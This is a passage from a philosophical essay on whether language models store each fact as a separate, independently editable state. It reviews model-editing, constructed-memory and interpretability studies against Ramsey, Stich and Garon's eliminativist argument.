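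How the rest of a network uses its memory is also poor evidence of how the memory is organized. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a completely localized memory, an MLP with three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer, using orthogonal embeddings. Facts share neurons only if they have the same subject and answer, such as Jack being born in Boston and Jack working there. This design needs 30,000 neurons for 100 subjects and 100 answers. The researchers then trained the attention weights to work out a relation from examples in the prompt, such as "Alice, New York; Bob, Chicago", and apply it to Jack. Attention learned a similar pattern whether it drew on this hand-built memory or on an MLP that had learned the facts by training.

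### Sixteen facts in one vector

In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the subject's embedding holds the facts and the MLP selects among them. The largest task in their main experiments had 4,096 subjects, each with 16 relations and random answers. Each subject has its own row in the embedding table, so facts about different subjects are stored separately, but all 16 facts about one subject share a row that can be as short as 128 numbers.

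They tested whether facts that share a row are separable. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that reads the answer from the subject's vector, then used it in reverse to calculate the smallest change that would replace one answer with another. When the vectors were large enough to hold all the facts, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the rest. They tried several versions of each change and reported the best one, which somewhat inflates the result. Still, the result directly demonstrates in a trained network what the two-weight example shows on paper.

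The separation gets worse when the embeddings are too small, mainly between facts about the same subject. With 48 numbers per embedding, the model answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave a true fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a person's workplace instead of their birthplace. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of errors.

Where the model stored the facts also depended on which weights the researchers trained. When they fixed the embeddings at random values and trained only the other weights, the model could still memorize everything, but for 16 relations it needed vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. A linear map could no longer recover the answers from the subject's embedding, so the attention and MLP weights must have held the facts. At a similar accuracy (55%), only 39% of this model's errors were true facts about the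 right subject.

To see whether large models resemble the first kind of network, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps to subject vectors in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They scored each map by averaging 1/rank for the right answer's first token, so a perfect map scores 1. At the best layer, the maps scored 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. For people, the score was already 0.44 at the input embeddings and peaked in the later half of the network. In a separate test on facts from Wikipedia, the right token ranked first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

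So the vectors of a large model contain many facts that a linear map can extract, though much of that information comes from the layers above the embedding table. These tests didn't alter the vectors, so they don't show that the models themselves extract facts this way, or that one fact in such a vector could change without the others.

### MLPs that store a given list

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, started from an arbitrary list of facts and calculated the weights of an MLP that stores it. The layer first turns each key into a short code for the answer, and a random matrix then expands the code into a vector that scores highest with the right answer. For each number in the code, the first step is

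$$c(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \sigma(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. This is the gated type of neuron that Llama 3 and Qwen3 use. The designer picks the vectors $\mathbf{g}_i$ at random and leaves them alone. What remains is an ordinary set of linear equations in the entries of the vectors $\mathbf{a}_i$, with one equation per fact.

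Dugan and colleagues proved that for almost any keys, these equations have a solution for every possible set of target codes, provided there are at least as many unknowns as facts. Each of the $h$ neurons has $d$ unknowns, so there can be up to $h$ times as many facts as key dimensions. A solution therefore exists both for the original codes and for codes that differ in only one fact, and the difference between the two solutions is a weight change that alters only that fact's code. The nonlinear gates restore independence to keys that had lost it, which makes an exact edit like (−1.4, 1.05) possible for each of them.

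Whether a fact also has its own weights depends on the form of the keys. In a special case that Dugan and colleagues use as an illustration, every key is all zeros except for one 1 and one −1. The solution then stores each number of a fact's code in one weight that no other fact uses. With ordinary keys, the same method generally spreads every fact over all the $\mathbf{a}_i$, but both versions return the same answers to the same questions.

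In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change a transformer's design to get it to use the finished MLP. They used a single layer, removed the residual connections, made the transformer share its embeddings with the MLP and fixed several of its weights. They explain that one of these changes was meant to keep the attention weights from storing the facts instead. On an invented task about books and their authors, they could then replace the MLP with one trained on different facts. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time without further training, and its loss on other words rose by about 3%.

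In the follow-up by Garcia and colleagues, replacing the MLP to change 10% of the facts scored 0.999 on a measure of whether the chosen facts changed, the other facts stayed intact and paraphrased questions were answered correctly. The best alternative, an editing method called AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. This shows that the memory as a whole is separable from the rest of that transformer. It is weaker evidence that the facts inside the memory are separable from one another, because the swap replaces every weight in the memory and requires the complete list of facts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon did much the same when they added one sentence to their list and trained Network B on it.

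The constructions also show only what is possible, which may differ from what training produces. MLPs that learned their facts by gradient descent needed about one-twentieth as many parameters as the ones Dugan and colleagues calculated, so training evidently finds a more compact arrangement. A proof about the calculated weights therefore doesn't guarantee that facts are as easy to separate in the learned ones.

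### What overlap does during training

Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, asked whether gradient descent can find a memory with overlapping keys. Their one-layer transformer reads a sequence of random tokens, one of which is marked, and must output the marked token's label. The embeddings are random and fixed. In the mathematical analysis, training consists of only three steps.

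After the first step, the matrix that maps tokens to labels is the sum of key–value terms from the two-weight example plus two kinds of error. One comes from the average of all the tokens in the sequence, and the other from the limited number of examples. The errors matter because the model has to learn from this matrix which token to attend to. Shorter embeddings overlap more, which lets the same number of weights store more facts but makes the errors harder to overcome. Longer sequences also make the errors harder to overcome, and more examples help.

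In a version without an MLP, doubling the number of tokens to learn required about four times as many weights when the sequences were about as long as the token list and the examples were few. With more examples, it required about 2.7 times as many. For shorter sequences, it required only twice as many, which is the best any such memory can do. Longer training with a standard optimizer brought even the hard case close to that limit.

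Training can therefore produce a superposed memory like the one Nichani and colleagues constructed, though it may need more data than it would with orthogonal keys. The result applies only loosely to large language models, because they also have to learn which words matter and their embeddings change during training. In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, changing the embeddings was enough to change where the facts were stored.

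## Whether the findings leave each fact a separate state of the network

Ramsey and colleagues gave three criteria for a separate belief: a person can gain or lose it separately from other beliefs, it can be active on one occasion and idle on another, and the people who hold it form a natural kind. None of these requires the belief to have its own location, so a language model could meet all three even if each of its facts is spread over thousands of neurons. In a memory whose contents are known, for example, two facts can share every weight and still change one at a time. The evidence from language models is strongest for separate gain and loss and weakest for natural kinds.

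### Gaining and losing one fact

Ramsey and colleagues did not dispute that a word processor stores a sentence separately if someone who knew enough about the computer could erase only that sentence. An engineer's edit to a network is therefore relevant evidence about whether the network stores each fact separately, even though Henry, in their example, forgot where his keys were without anyone intervening.

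ROME's edits usually carried over to paraphrased prompts and did little damage to answers about similar subjects. The added fact is separate from the rest, even though it is spread across a whole layer, because ROME adds one matrix to that layer's weights, and subtracting the matrix restores the original model, apart from rounding errors. An engineer knows what to subtract only because the editing program calculated it, and training leaves no such record for the facts that a model learns from text.

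Losing a learned fact is harder to demonstrate, because an edit can change an answer without changing whatever produced the old one. Suppose an engineer attached a filter to Network A that reversed its output whenever the input was the code for "Dogs have fur". The network would then classify that sentence as false and keep its other fifteen answers, but its weights would still store all sixteen sentences as before. If this counted as losing a fact, every system would keep its facts separate, and the mark would not distinguish one system from another. An edit in a later layer that outweighs the old answer works much like the filter.

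*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an ICLR blog post, argues that forgetting in a network is "more like suppression than deletion". Many layers encode each fact redundantly, it says, so a single update rarely removes every path to the old answer, which often comes back. The post bases this on the general structure of networks, not on experiments, but people draw the same distinction about themselves. Someone who can't think of a name at dinner but remembers it in bed never lost the belief. To show that a model has lost a fact, an experimenter would have to check that neither rewording the question nor a little further training on other text brings the old answer back.

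A fact added by ROME is also narrower than a belief. A person who thought the Space Needle had moved to Paris would stop naming it as a landmark of Seattle, but the edited model continues to do so. The unit that can be added or removed is a one-way association from a subject to an answer. This makes it harder to call the association a belief, but it can still count as separate, since it is a smaller unit than Ramsey and colleagues required.

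### Active and idle facts in a two-step question

Unlike Network A, language models can answer questions that combine two facts, which allows a test closer to Clouseau's inference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced one such answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorized the whole completion.

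To find out, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP neurons, made up of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They then calculated how strongly the features active on this prompt raised or lowered one another and drew the result as an attribution graph. The substitute is imperfect, so they added terms for whatever it failed to reproduce and copied the attention patterns from the original run. In the graph, Dallas features raised Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to raise "Austin". A shortcut that skipped this reasoning also contributed.

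Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

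The researchers chose this example because it worked, and they report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example is still good evidence that a model can sometimes use an intermediate result, but it is weaker evidence about stored facts. The swap replaces an activation, which lasts only while the model processes the prompt, and Ramsey and colleagues refused to count such passing states as beliefs. The Texas features also represent Texas itself, not a proposition about it. They would presumably be active if the prompt asked for the capital of Texas, which the model could answer without knowing where Dallas is.

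The swap gives indirect evidence about stored facts. When California replaced Texas, the model had to use a link between California and Sacramento that had no visible effect on its original answer. This looks like one fact becoming active while another becomes inactive. But Network A also gives different answers to different inputs, and Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the same weights produce all of them.

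An experimenter would have to change the stored links to meet that reply. They could edit one copy of the model to make Houston the capital of Texas, and another to make Fresno the capital of California. If only the Texas edit changed the answer to the Dallas question, that would be strong evidence that the model used the fact about Texas in the inference and not the fact about California. If neither edit changed the answer, the model might have used the shortcut, or the Texas edit might have missed the path that the inference uses.

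The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found don't bring back the indeterminacy that Ramsey and colleagues described, which is about which of two different beliefs Clouseau used. If a model can retrieve a single fact by two routes, it has used that fact whichever route it took. The Dallas shortcut is closer to Clouseau's case, because a memorized link from the Dallas question to Austin is a different piece of information from the two facts in the longer route. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model used both routes, which is one of the possibilities that common sense allows for Clouseau.

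Experiments that remove parts of a network have trouble when either of two causes is enough to produce the answer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such cases to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. Yetman proposes rerunning the model on the same input and disabling one cause at a time. If the answer survives each removal, it had two sufficient causes.

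That doesn't follow, for the reason Stich gave against Clark's counterfactual test. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice goes to her office only to talk to her research assistant, but if she had not wanted to, an inactive desire to send e-mail might have taken her there anyway. Rerunning a network with one part missing can't distinguish Alice's case from that of the burning house. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in later layers, which suggests that language models contain cases like Alice's.

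This difficulty applies to methods that remove something. An experimenter can also measure what each part contributes in an unmodified run, as Chughtai and colleagues did for attention heads. An idle backup would contribute little or nothing in that run, so this measurement can settle whether a route was active in a transformer, as long as the experimenter can separate that route's contribution from the others.

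### What models that know the same fact have in common

Ramsey and colleagues held that networks storing the fact that dogs have fur share no feature that connectionist theory can describe. Testing this on language models would require looking for something present in every model that can recall that Dallas is in Texas and absent from models that can't. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models, but they studied where models recall facts in general, and a processing stage used for every fact can't distinguish models that recall a particular fact from those that don't.

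Comparing models weight by weight would be the wrong test because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An engineer can rearrange them, along with their weights, without changing any output. Network A's four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways, giving up to 24 different lists of weights for the same computation. So the many differences that Ramsey and colleagues saw between Networks A and B are poor evidence that the two had nothing in common. Individual neurons can still match when one model started from another's weights, as with the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

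Unrelated models would more likely share a role. For example, each might have some direction that becomes active when the prompt mentions Dallas and that changes the answer about the capital when an experimenter replaces it. Yetman supports looking for features at this level with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. Explaining this through its neurons and muscles would produce a list of alternatives, one for each set of conditions, whereas an explanation that mentions its goal and its sense of where the feeder is covers them all. Ramsey and colleagues took a similar list to show that the networks do not form a kind. On Yetman's view, it may show only that the description is too detailed.

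A description of what these models share could be so loose that it means only "whatever makes the model answer Texas", which would group the models by their behavior. A useful description would also have to predict something else, such as that replacing the Texas direction in any of these models will change its answer about the governor too. Lindsey and colleagues made their swap in only one model, so it is an open question whether knowing a given fact is a natural kind among language models.

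### Budding and Davies on tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge, while a system conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about pointy ears and to one about slitted pupils, and its answers may not reveal which one guides it. For a system to have tacit knowledge of a rule, something inside it must work in the way the rule describes, even if the system never states the rule.

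As Budding presents the account, it has three requirements:

- The inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- The internal causes must follow the pattern of those meanings. If a network answers "Paris" however someone asks about the Eiffel Tower's location, one mechanism, a "causal common factor", must be behind all of those answers, and a different one must be behind its answers about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorized each wording separately would fail.
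- All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share a property that engages the common mechanism.

Davies thought distributed networks could not meet the last requirement because they represent a word differently in different contexts. For instance, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for it in "a cup of coffee".

Budding replies by relaxing the requirement, asking only that a model give similar inputs nearby vectors, which tend to set off the same processing. Davies's own example may not need this concession. Llama 3 looks up the same vector for the token "coffee" wherever it occurs and mixes in the context only afterwards, so the two phrases do share an identical property at the bottom of the network. The relaxed requirement is more useful for paraphrases that have no words in common.

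Budding relies on ROME for evidence of common mechanisms, because its edits behave roughly as they should if they alter a causal common factor. The edits mostly leave unrelated answers unchanged, which bears directly on whether facts are separate. Their success on paraphrases is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME acts at the subject's name, and the paraphrases all contain that name and so trigger the edit. Even if the original model kept a separate association for each wording in its later layers, a strong enough push towards the new answer at the name could override them all. Such separate associations are a realistic possibility, since Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of most facts had largely different knowledge neurons in Llama 3 8B.

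Budding calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges that a common factor may extend over several layers, that causal tracing may miss it, and that superposition may blur the boundaries between factors. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is a kind of belief. A person can use a belief for many purposes, whereas tacit knowledge, such as a speaker's grasp of grammar, may work only in particular tasks. Still, a causal common factor for each fact would be close to what Ramsey and colleagues thought Network A lacked.

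### Stored associations between directions

Beckmann describes what such a factor might look like in the weights. In the simplest case, one weight connects a "Michael Jordan" feature to a "basketball player" feature, and that weight stores the fact. Superposition seems to rule this out, because it spreads each feature over many neurons. Beckmann answers that the weights still store the association, only now between two directions instead of two neurons. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the direction for Michael Jordan, $\mathbf{b}$ the direction for basketball players and $W$ the weight matrix, one way to write the strength of the association is

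$$s = \mathbf{b}\cdot(W\mathbf{a})$$

This is a single number, though it may depend on every weight in the matrix. Such a number exists for any two directions, including those for unrelated concepts such as Michael Jordan and marsupials, even in untrained networks. An association can count as a stored fact only if its number stands out from these background values. It has a separate state only if an editor can also change it without changing the others, which depends on how the directions overlap, as in the memory with two weights.

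Beckmann admits that the example is idealized and that "recall" may be only one way to read the mathematics. The same matrix multiplication can be described as retrieving stored outputs for each input feature or as combining many input features into each output. To turn this into an empirical difference, Beckmann proposes measuring how far one input feature dominates an output feature $k$, where $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$:

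$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A ratio near 1 would suggest recall, and a ratio near 0 would suggest combination. However, the measure would misclassify many ordinary facts. If 500 independent facts each link a different athlete to "basketball player" with equal strength, the ratio is 1/500, the same as for a detector that combines 500 equally weighted cues. Beckmann also mentions a variant that scales each weight by how active its input is in a given run. If only Jordan's feature is active, this ratio is 1. The variant is more promising because it would also show which association the network used in that run.

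### Representation and separateness

Yetman argues that representations drive some of what language models do. On this account, a system represents something if an internal state carries information about it, the system can use that information, doing so enables behavior that holds up when conditions change slightly, and the state helps cause the behavior. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient but does not claim they are necessary. Yetman proposed them partly in response to Ramsey's 2017 complaint that researchers were calling almost any causal step between a network's input and output a representation.

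The rival view is that a language model works like a huge look-up table, matching inputs with memorized outputs. Yetman's evidence against it includes a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Even when its training data left out a quarter of the game tree, it made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for a version trained without the gap. Researchers later found a direction in its activations that records who holds each square. Reversing that record for one square changed the model's predicted moves to fit the altered board.

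Showing that a model does not use a look-up table gives no support to the idea that its facts are separate. A look-up table has an entry for each item, and anyone can erase one entry and keep the rest, so it easily passes the test of gain and loss. Look-up is also a natural explanation for a fact like Merkel's mother tongue, which a model can't derive from a general rule with any certainty. Yetman accepts that look-up explains some of what models do, and takes no position on whether their representations are beliefs.

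Yetman takes a more relevant check from the philosopher Harding. One internal state can carry information about several things at once. To see whether the information about two of them can change independently, an experimenter alters one and tests whether a probe can still read the other. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar when they changed one fact in a subject's vector and usually left the rest intact, though only in a small network with enough capacity to store all its facts.

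Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that a representation must be capable of being wrong, as well as carry information and have effects. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe detects "plural" in the model's activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that a mistaken internal state caused the error. They add that calling the state mistaken requires a theory of what it is supposed to track, which usually appeals to what training selected it for.

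The same test could help separate the facts in a two-step inference. When a model gives the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas, it may have retrieved the wrong state, or retrieved Texas but then the wrong capital. If correcting the state to Texas also corrects the answer, the mistake was probably in the step from Dallas to Texas.

### From "not found in one place" to "not a separate state"

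A philosopher who agrees with Ramsey could reply that these results concern only dispositions. ROME changes what a model is disposed to answer, and an association between two directions is a disposition for one to activate the other. But Ramsey and colleagues' objection to dispositions in 1990 was that those of a distributed network are "functionally inseparable". They inferred this from Network A's shared weights. The constructed memories refute the general inference, because their facts share weights and can still change separately. Experiments would have to show whether the same is true of facts in GPT-J or Llama.

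Ramsey and colleagues also inferred that no distinct state represents each proposition because nobody could identify a part of the network for it. Searches for knowledge neurons and the attempt to explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport mainly test whether a fact has a small, readable store. A fact can lack such a store and still have a separate state, as a ROME edit does when an engineer can subtract it from a whole layer. Conversely, a single neuron may serve many facts, as Pythia's baseball neuron does. Egan makes a related point about the wider argument, noting that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday view of middle-sized objects, but that this doesn't imply there are no tables or chairs.

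In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues put the burden of proof on their critics. There is now serious reason to think that networks can store facts separately, because some edits change one answer across many wordings, and some small networks have facts that share weights but change separately. Anyone who claims that a language model's facts are inseparable therefore has to support that claim, for example by showing that removing one fact always disturbs others. Those who claim that each fact a model learned from text has its own separate state also need to show that such facts can be removed one at a time, rather than overridden, and that neither a new wording nor a little further training on other text brings them back.
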